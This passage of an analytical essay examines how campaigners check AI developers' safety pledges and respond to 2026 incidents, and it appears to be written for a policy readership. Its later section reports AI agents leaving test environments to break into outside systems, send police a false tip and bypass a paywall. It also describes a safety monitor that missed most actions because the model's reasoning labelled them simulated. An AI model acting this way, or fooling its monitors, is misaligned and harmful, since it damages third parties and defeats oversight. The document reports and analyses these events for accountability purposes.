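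The court's protection does not cover the pay of companies that help disabled people live at home, so a person can keep the same budget and still lose that help. In 2022 legislators raised the companies' pay, partly to fund services linked to the new system. In 2026 they cut it by $21.8 million, and some argued that the money was for a budget tool that never arrived. Together with an earlier cut, this reduced the companies' rates by 10%, though the bill's supporters said rates would still be 33% higher than four years before. One owner said some providers would close, the Idaho Capital Sun reported in *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026).

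The department had told legislators that the court ordered it to find a completely different model. According to Winmill, the publisher withdrew after the court refused to keep its manual secret. Legislators who heard only the department's version could easily have blamed the court for the whole delay. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat implementation as a separate stage that needs continued pressure. In Idaho, implementation has already lasted longer than the lawsuit that led to the settlement.

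### Where the same argument would work

Due process binds public bodies, so the Constitution does not require a private employer to explain why its algorithm rejected a job applicant, though other laws may. The person suing must also have lost, or be about to lose, a benefit that the law entitles them to, rather than one that officials may grant or refuse. Plaintiffs need lawyers too, and by 2016 those in the Idaho case had earned $400,234 in fees, which the state had to pay under a civil rights law.

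The argument applies to private developers only through their government customers. The 2023 ruling bound the state but not the association, which could keep its manual private by giving up Idaho as a customer. The ACLU of Idaho reported that 20 states and the District of Columbia used the scale, so the association had other customers. A company that sells AI systems to many governments could make the same choice. The people affected would no longer be subject to a secret system, but they would not learn how it had worked in their cases, and it would still be used on people in other states.

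A government can avoid such a dispute by requiring disclosure in the purchase contract. Before Idaho chose the Supports Intensity Scale, a working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three assessments. Winmill found no sign that anyone had foreseen a dispute over the manual.

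## Companies' voluntary safety pledges: checking them from published documents

The Idaho plaintiffs could hold the state to the Constitution, and a court could order the state to hand over the evidence. AI developers have made many safety promises since 2023, but campaigners who want to hold them to those promises have usually had neither advantage, because the companies wrote the promises themselves and decide what to publish about whether they keep them.

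### The main pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangers, and to help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound. They also promised to report publicly what their models can do and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

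In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord at a security conference in Munich, promising to act against deceptive AI content in elections. That May, 16 companies made a third set of promises at a summit in Seoul. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to explain whether governments and other outsiders help assess their models, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a document describing how a developer will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them.

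At least 12 companies had published or announced a safety framework by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Most frameworks set thresholds, such as a model giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and commit the developer to tighter security or limits on release as a model approaches a threshold. Most also describe when the developer would halt development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

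### Scoring 16 companies on the White House pledges

The White House created no mechanism for checking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check this from published documents. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators worded as closely as possible to the original text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports.

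The mean score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the mean was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. One passage of the paper gives that mean as 22.9%, but it could not have exceeded 21%, because none of the other five companies earned all three available points.

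A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence good enough to earn the point. It doesn't prove that a company broke its pledge, because the companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how they do it. A company that described its defences in detail could also help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both objections, but argue that most companies could disclose more without any risk, since at least one company earned each of the three points.

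The scores can also overstate how well a company is doing. The highest mean, 92%, was for marking AI-generated pictures and sound, but many companies earned those points automatically because they don't make such models. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it has partnerships with child safety organisations, although, as the researchers note, encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. A campaigner can fairly use the study to say that 11 companies have not shown that they protect their model weights, but not that they broke their pledges.

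### Writing to the companies that signed the election accord

In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to all 27 signatories of the election accord to ask about their pledges, and 12 replied. It combined their answers with replies to an earlier letter from Senator Mark Warner and updates on the accord's website. In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), it rated each pledge as met, partly met or not reported. It accepted the companies' claims without checking them, so a rating of "met" means only that a company described its actions in convincing detail.

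The replies varied in detail and speed. Google told Warner about a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers, whereas X told him that its "safety teams remain alert" and named no specific measures. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, answered the Brennan Center within three hours with a link to an update it had already published. Amazon replied twelve days after the deadline with a general statement that did not mention elections.

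Asking a company directly makes its silence more informative. A company may leave something off its website through caution or oversight, but if it doesn't answer a direct question about a public promise, it has probably chosen not to answer or has nothing to report. The election accord included a pledge of transparency to the public, so a company that reported nothing was arguably breaking that pledge, even if it had kept the others. The method's weakness is that the company chooses which evidence to provide. The Brennan Center recommended that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, with outside experts supervising the auditors.

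### Where a breach would show

How much campaigners can check without an auditor depends largely on what the company promised. Some breaches are visible in the public record, outsiders can find others by testing the product, and some appear only in the company's internal files.

Signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit in February 2025, and anyone can check from the public record whether they did. Late that year METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories without a framework, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. There was some room for argument about other signatories. IBM, for example, had published a summary of its existing AI governance practices, but METR did not count it as a framework for severe risks.

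Outsiders can test Amazon's promise to mark AI-generated pictures by using the product. Schrantz (2025), answering the Brennan Center for Amazon, wrote that the company's image generator adds an invisible watermark and attaches metadata, a record of where the picture came from. A tester could generate a few hundred pictures and check each file for the metadata, and a single file without it would be a counterexample worth publishing. The watermark is harder to check because testers need a detection tool, which normally only the company can supply. The White House pledges include providing such tools, so that promise is more useful than it looks. Testing can't show that a company always keeps a pledge, but it can find breaches with little effort, as users of Grok's account did after X announced its limits.

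OpenAI's earlier commitment to spend 20% of its resources on safety research can be checked only inside the company. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff asks for a pause on OpenAI's products in Hawaii until it reinstates that commitment and adopts other safeguards. To check whether OpenAI ever kept it, an outsider would need to know the company's total resources, who used them, and which projects counted as safety research. A project that makes a model both safer and more useful could be counted either way. The result also depends on when the total is measured. If a company promises a fifth of its computing power and then triples its capacity, a fifth of the original amount is less than 7% of the new total.

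Promises to protect model weights are also hard to check. In its reply, which the Brennan Center published alongside Schrantz's, Google says it trains and stores its models on its own infrastructure under its own security framework. A theft would suggest that this protection had failed, but outsiders cannot confirm that it is working.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models then available, on 25 March 2025 without any account of its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics considered this a breach of Google's promises to the White House and at Seoul. Google's head of product for Gemini had already explained the omission by saying that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a model card, which describes a model and its tests, at the production launch. But according to TIME, Google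 had by then opened the model to all of its free users.

Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. Twelve days later it published a 17-page version that described specific evaluations and mentioned external testers without naming them. A longer technical report followed in June.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, made the delay into a political issue in Britain. In July, a member of parliament asked the government whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. The minister's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), was that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and it gave no view on whether Google had. PauseAI's volunteers also emailed their representatives, and on 29 August, 60 parliamentarians from across the UK signed an open letter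 to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 parliamentary signatories, they asked the company to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- commit to a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models
- name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, and say when they did so

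Other companies had done much the same. OpenAI published the safety report on its Deep Research tool 22 days late, and xAI had released Grok 4 in July without one. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. In Keck and Sikkink's terms, the campaigners chose the company most vulnerable to pressure from the people they could recruit.

The wording of the Seoul commitments makes the case against Google less clear than the letter suggests. They required companies to assess risks before deployment, and Google says it did. They set no deadline for publishing the results, and allowed companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The campaigners' own background document, PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, argues that the late report broke the spirit of the promise to assess risks, but that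 Google explicitly broke the promise to explain how governments were involved, because it would not tell reporters when they asked. I think the second complaint is much stronger, since Google could have answered that question in one sentence.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models go through rigorous checks. It also told TIME that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model, along with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute had received the model only after its release. The campaign thus obtained the missing information after five months. This information partly supported the critics, because a government tester cannot influence the decision to release a model if it receives the model afterward.

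Google did better with its next major model. When Gemini 3 launched in November 2025, The Stack's coverage linked to a separate safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, complained that Google still had not named its external testers. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among them and announced a closer partnership with the AI Security Institute. The campaign may have contributed to these changes, but Google did not credit it, and the EU rules on general-purpose models that began to apply in August may also have contributed.

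### The allegation against OpenAI under SB 53

Google's critics could only appeal to its reputation, but California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives some safety promises legal force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, meaning events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and to follow it. It also bans misleading statements about compliance. Developers still write their own frameworks and can change them.

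In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken a California AI safety law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

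OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it released with the model, it said that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode disagreed that the text was ambiguous, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

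Both sides could quote the framework and the safety report because OpenAI had published them. But even if OpenAI's reading is right, an outsider can't easily check whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

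OpenAI also handled its doubts about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied the associated safeguards because it could not rule this out. For autonomy, it relied on imperfect tests and expert judgement to justify leaving the other safeguards off. That may be reasonable, but the published documents don't contain enough information to judge.

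The allegation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars if the state pursues and proves it. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so the public could not tell whether the law was being enforced, even though the alleged breach concerned a published promise.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it called for the law to go further (Fortune, 2026). There is little reason to credit the Midas Project with this change. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems the month before, and one expert suggested that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead over its competitors.

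### Changing the promise

A company can also close the gap between promise and practice by weakening the promise. The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach as long as they publicly explain why. A revision is therefore not a breach in itself, but weakening a framework without giving reasons is hard to reconcile with that condition.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, moved to another document or disappeared. The table shows six of the twelve revisions.

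| Revision | Weakened, moved or removed | Strengthened | Added | Changes not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, to version 2 (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Anthropic, to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, to version 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
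| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

The 75% excludes the 173 new commitments. If they are included, just under half of all changes weakened or removed something. The last column counts changes that a reader could not identify from the company's own explanation, including those where it mentioned only the general subject. Across the eight revisions that came with an explanation, the share was 64%, or 30% if a mention of the general subject is enough. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

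These figures depend on judgements about what counts as a weaker promise. A language model did the first round of coding and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no second person coded the changes independently. Other models that repeated part of the work put some changes in different categories, but still found that most changes weakened the promises.

Individual changes are easier to assess. Google DeepMind's framework sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The older version gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". In its announcement, Google described its thresholds as "sharpened". In its earlier framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The 2025 version leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list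 of changes mentions this.

The third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. In a long explanation, the company argued broadly that a developer that stops alone may leave the field to less careful competitors. The argument is serious, since one company's pause would not make a rival's model any safer. But the original pledge mattered because competitors might keep going, since a promise to stop is easy to keep when everyone else has stopped. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises Anthropic for revising the policy without consulting governments or outside researchers, and argues that each company that lowers its standards gives the others a commercial reason to follow.

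Some changes that weaken a published pledge may be improvements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company may have learned that its first commitments were badly designed, or may have simplified a public document while tightening its internal procedures. Without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell these cases from a retreat.

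### Does exposing gaps discourage clear pledges?

Campaigners who publicise broken promises may lead companies to promise less. Campaigners can more easily show that a company has broken a commitment to act when AI doubles the speed of research than one that refers to "historical rates". OpenAI's defence under SB 53 also rested on unclear wording. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little more than a safety plan of the company's choice and honesty about it. Because companies can now be fined for a breach, their lawyers have a reason to keep that plan vague.

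There is not much evidence yet that companies weaken their pledges for fear of exposure. According to Zhu, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them in revisions made before SB 53 took effect, and 72% did afterwards, though there were too few revisions to show whether the law had any influence. Google published more about its next model after critics exposed the gap in 2025. Anthropic cited its competitors, not its critics, to explain its weaker pledge. Competition seems a better explanation for the weaker pledges than fear of exposure, although a company is unlikely to admit to that fear.

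The greater problem for accountability politics is that a company can easily alter its own promise. The Soviet leadership could not rewrite the Helsinki Accords, because 34 other states had also signed them. AI developers can replace a file on their websites, and Zhu found nine cases in which they had changed a framework's text without giving it a new version number or web address. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so readers can see its list of changes but can't check the list against the earlier texts.

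Campaigners therefore have to keep copies of companies' promises as well as evidence of their conduct. The Midas Project logs edits to AI companies' policies, and METR's *Published company policies* lists successive versions of Anthropic's policy. SB 53 helps only a little, because it requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but not a list of what changed. Zhu proposes that the law require such a list, showing whether each commitment became stronger or weaker. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of many of its revisions. For the one revision Zhu traced in full, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries missed two.

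## AI agents that broke into real systems, 2026: campaigning on the companies' own disclosures

Campaigners who check safety pledges can usually see only what a company chooses to publish. In the summer of 2026, AI companies took the unusual step of publishing accounts of their own models breaking into other organisations' computer systems. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks by issuing commands and using the internet without a person approving each step. In November, four non-profits used these accounts in a lawsuit that asks a California court to halt development of the most advanced models.

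### How the incidents became public

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Within a day it found that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were told they had no internet access, but an outside firm's test environment had been left connected by mistake. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

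The UK's AI Security Institute published the next case. Meta and Google then confirmed break-ins by their own models, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The October cases in the table and the OpenAI case of 23 September come from press reports cited in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

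| Became public | Developer | What the models did | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Entered Hugging Face's systems | Company report |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Entered three organisations' systems | Company's search of its test records |
| 4 August | Anthropic | Took unauthorised actions online during British tests | Government tester |
| August | Meta | Entered another company's systems | Press and company confirmation |
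| 9 September | Anthropic | Entered a further outside system in January | Company's second search |
| September | Google | Entered three companies' systems | Press and company confirmation |
| 23 September | OpenAI | Entered an Australian government database and tried other targets | Press |
| 12 October | Anthropic | Sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | Officials, through the press |
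| 25 October | Anthropic | Got past a paywall on Georgia's vote-count data | Press |

Few of these accounts started with the people affected. The mothers in the Plaza de Mayo knew that their children were missing, but an organisation may not know that an AI agent has entered its systems until the developer tells it. Public incident databases also depend on developers' disclosures. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs one. Its AI-generated entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, covers the three organisations in Anthropic's July post. Anthropic disclosed the fourth organisation the following week.

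### What only the companies can see

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to the three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in the British tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. A company could quote the first rate and a campaigner could quote the second, but neither measures how often such a model would do this in general. The 141,006 runs are those in which Anthropic believed in July that Claude could have reached the internet, while the British testers had deliberately given the model internet access. To calculate a useful rate, an outsider would need to know how many of Anthropic's runs really had a connection and what the model did with it.

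A transcript records a run in full, including the model's written reasoning and every action it took. Anthropic released the transcript of the most serious of its four incidents. In July it withheld the rest to protect the organisations affected. That is a sound reason, but outsiders have to trust the company's reading of the other runs.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days that two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI's offices. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they mark. According to METR (2026), the first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI deserves credit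 for that, but the investigators depended on its invitation, while air accident investigators don't need one from the airline.

The investigators also examined only part of what happened. According to METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a reposted summary, they did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. Information on these subjects could show whether OpenAI had earlier warnings and what it did about them. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still listed things the company had not disclosed.

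There had been near misses elsewhere. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR urged companies to log such cases systematically and open the worst to deeper investigation. Employees could also reveal internal warnings. Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that in May Connecticut passed whistleblower protections covering the most advanced models, but such a law protects only people who decide to speak.

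Investigators with good access may still be unable to publish much of what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

### Anthropic's investigation of itself

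On 9 September Anthropic published a long assessment of its incidents, including the one from January. Its first search had missed that case because it overlooked a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR, as SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* also noted. Preparing for an outside investigation had therefore uncovered the case before the investigators started work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company reported no further cases of similar severity.

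The assessment also withdrew much of the July explanation. Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends). It had taken the models' written reasoning, which described the targets as simulated, as evidence of what the models believed. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

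Its researchers had since tested the explanation by restarting a model partway through an incident, changing the evidence it saw and comparing what it did next. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have made more difference.

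The same method undermined July's most reassuring finding, that Anthropic's newest model had stopped by itself once it identified its target as real. When the researchers reran that model, it usually continued the attack, so the original result may have been luck.

Anthropic also disclosed a training decision that outsiders could not have discovered. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot properly complete a task. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, though it found no single root cause.

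These admissions are more credible because they go against Anthropic's interests, but Anthropic also chose the questions and the methods. When it tested a monitor built on a Claude model, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, apparently because the reasoning in the transcript described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Claude also reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts and could have missed cases in the same way, although it did find the four known ones.

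The British tests show that a second examiner can offer a different explanation of the same results. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute published separate reports on the tests on 23 October. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may be better trained, or they may more often recognise that they are being tested. If they are recognising tests, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

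METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period concerned and to employees, who may share confidential information. An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing.

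### The lawsuit of 12 November

Four non-profits filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court: the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the online safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI). Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

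California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its ban on unlawful practices borrows from other laws, so a plaintiff who shows that a business practice breaks some other law can ask a court to stop it under this one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

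- having AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human ability in most areas) or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, which is a harm to health or to the use of property that affects a whole community. The property here includes computer systems.

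The evidence is strongest on hacking, because the companies have admitted break-ins. The plaintiffs would still have to show that a company is legally responsible for an intrusion it didn't intend, and that intrusions during internal tests count as deployment. They will find it much harder to show that trying to build general intelligence is unlawful, since no statute clearly forbids it.

**Standing.** The plaintiffs must also show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to use the Unfair Competition Law only if the practice cost them money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms these models threaten. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer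 Aetna, provided that the organisation was responding to the practice and not just preparing its lawsuit. The companies can reply that the Alliance for Secure AI already planned to campaign about AI, so it diverted nothing. Public Citizen and Heat Initiative, which have other causes, may find diversion easier to prove. If the argument succeeds, the groups won't need an individual victim, which helps when the victims may not know what happened.

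The groups want an order that stops the companies from developing or deploying new advanced models. A judge could more easily order a company to isolate its test environments or admit inspectors. California courts may also decline cases under this law that would require them to set complex economic policy, and the defendants will probably ask the court to do so. In September, Florida asked the judge in its own case for a narrower order that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

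Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately reply to reporters. None had filed a response by 13 November, a day after the lawsuit began. California normally gives defendants 30 days from the date they receive the papers, so the first formal replies were not due before mid-December.

### Which tactics the suit combines

The plaintiffs' information politics relies on facts they did not have to collect. Their complaint opens with a list of incidents that includes break-ins, a false police tip and a paywalled web page. It also cites reports that companies were investigating thousands of other possible incidents. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) refers to systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks", but none of the incidents in the opening list involves a bioweapon.

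The executives' warnings serve as symbolic politics. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, once compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". People who know nothing about test environments can understand that a chief executive sees a one-in-four chance of disaster and keeps building. The plaintiffs also quote a 2015 remark by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark sounds more like a joke than a forecast, and the defence will presumably say so.

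Citing the warnings resembles accountability politics, but Amodei promised nothing by estimating a risk, whereas the signatories of the Helsinki Accords had promised to respect human rights. The plaintiffs can use his words to show that the companies knew of the danger, but not that they broke a commitment. Their best evidence may be the prospectus that Anthropic amended two days before the suit. They say the company warned in it that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This statement is harder to dismiss than an interview because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued. But lawyers also tend to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus to avoid such suits.

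The plaintiffs would get material leverage from the court, which could stop the companies' most valuable work. They have little moral leverage, because it is hard to shame an executive by revealing a danger he has already described on television.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Public Citizen had instead tried to shame the companies over regulation. On 28 August it accused the industry of "staggering and disgusting" hypocrisy for warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation, Common Dreams reported in *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026). This is closer to accountability politics, since Public Citizen was comparing what the companies say with what they have done. The charge fits OpenAI, which lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, better than Anthropic, which endorsed the bill.

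The companies have responded by saying they now want rules. Anthropic wrote in September that it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing the development of advanced AI. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said governments have "an important role to play in setting robust safety standards", and that policies should cover the whole industry and "not just one company". He also said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. He said this after Florida asked for its order, but the July break-in had already given OpenAI a reason to pause, so Florida's request may not have caused the pause.

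### Whether candour costs more than silence

Anthropic's disclosures led to some bad headlines, such as TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, called the September assessment one of the year's more uncomfortable assessments. All the incidents in the complaint's opening paragraph involve OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies that had published the most. American and European regulators also sent their first known demands to these two companies. A competitor's lawyer could easily conclude that it is safer to publish less.

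The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leading developers and had serious incidents, so they would have attracted attention anyway. Google, Meta and SpaceX had published less about such incidents, but the non-profits sued them too. Public caution has also led to a lawsuit. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development (ABC News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The same four companies were also sued for refusing to stop, within two months of the subscribers' suit.

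Companies still have a reason to stay silent, because silence would often work. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic itself did not know about the January case for about seven months. But OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look. Campaigners could reduce the disadvantage of disclosing by demanding the same detail from companies that have published little, instead of concentrating on those that have published most.

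### Reporting duties and official inquiries

A legal duty to report removes some of the advantage a company gains by staying silent, because every company has to meet it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, and a similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

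SB 53 would probably not have forced companies to disclose most of the summer's break-ins. Under the law, companies must report a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reports go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public records requests, so campaigners will see only an anonymised annual summary.

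The deadline also starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company that never searches its transcripts may have nothing to report. Anthropic published its first three cases six days after finding them, well within California's limit, but the earliest had happened in April.

Regulators can demand records without waiting for a company to volunteer them. On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) formally demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarised. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency is using its power over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it may be more interested in what the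 companies told their customers than in the harm to Hugging Face. It had announced no outcome by early December.

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not apply to these incidents because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though its drafters presumably had in mind planned trials, not an internet connection left open. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open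 formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

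## Mandatory independent audits: New York City's hiring law and the new state laws on frontier AI

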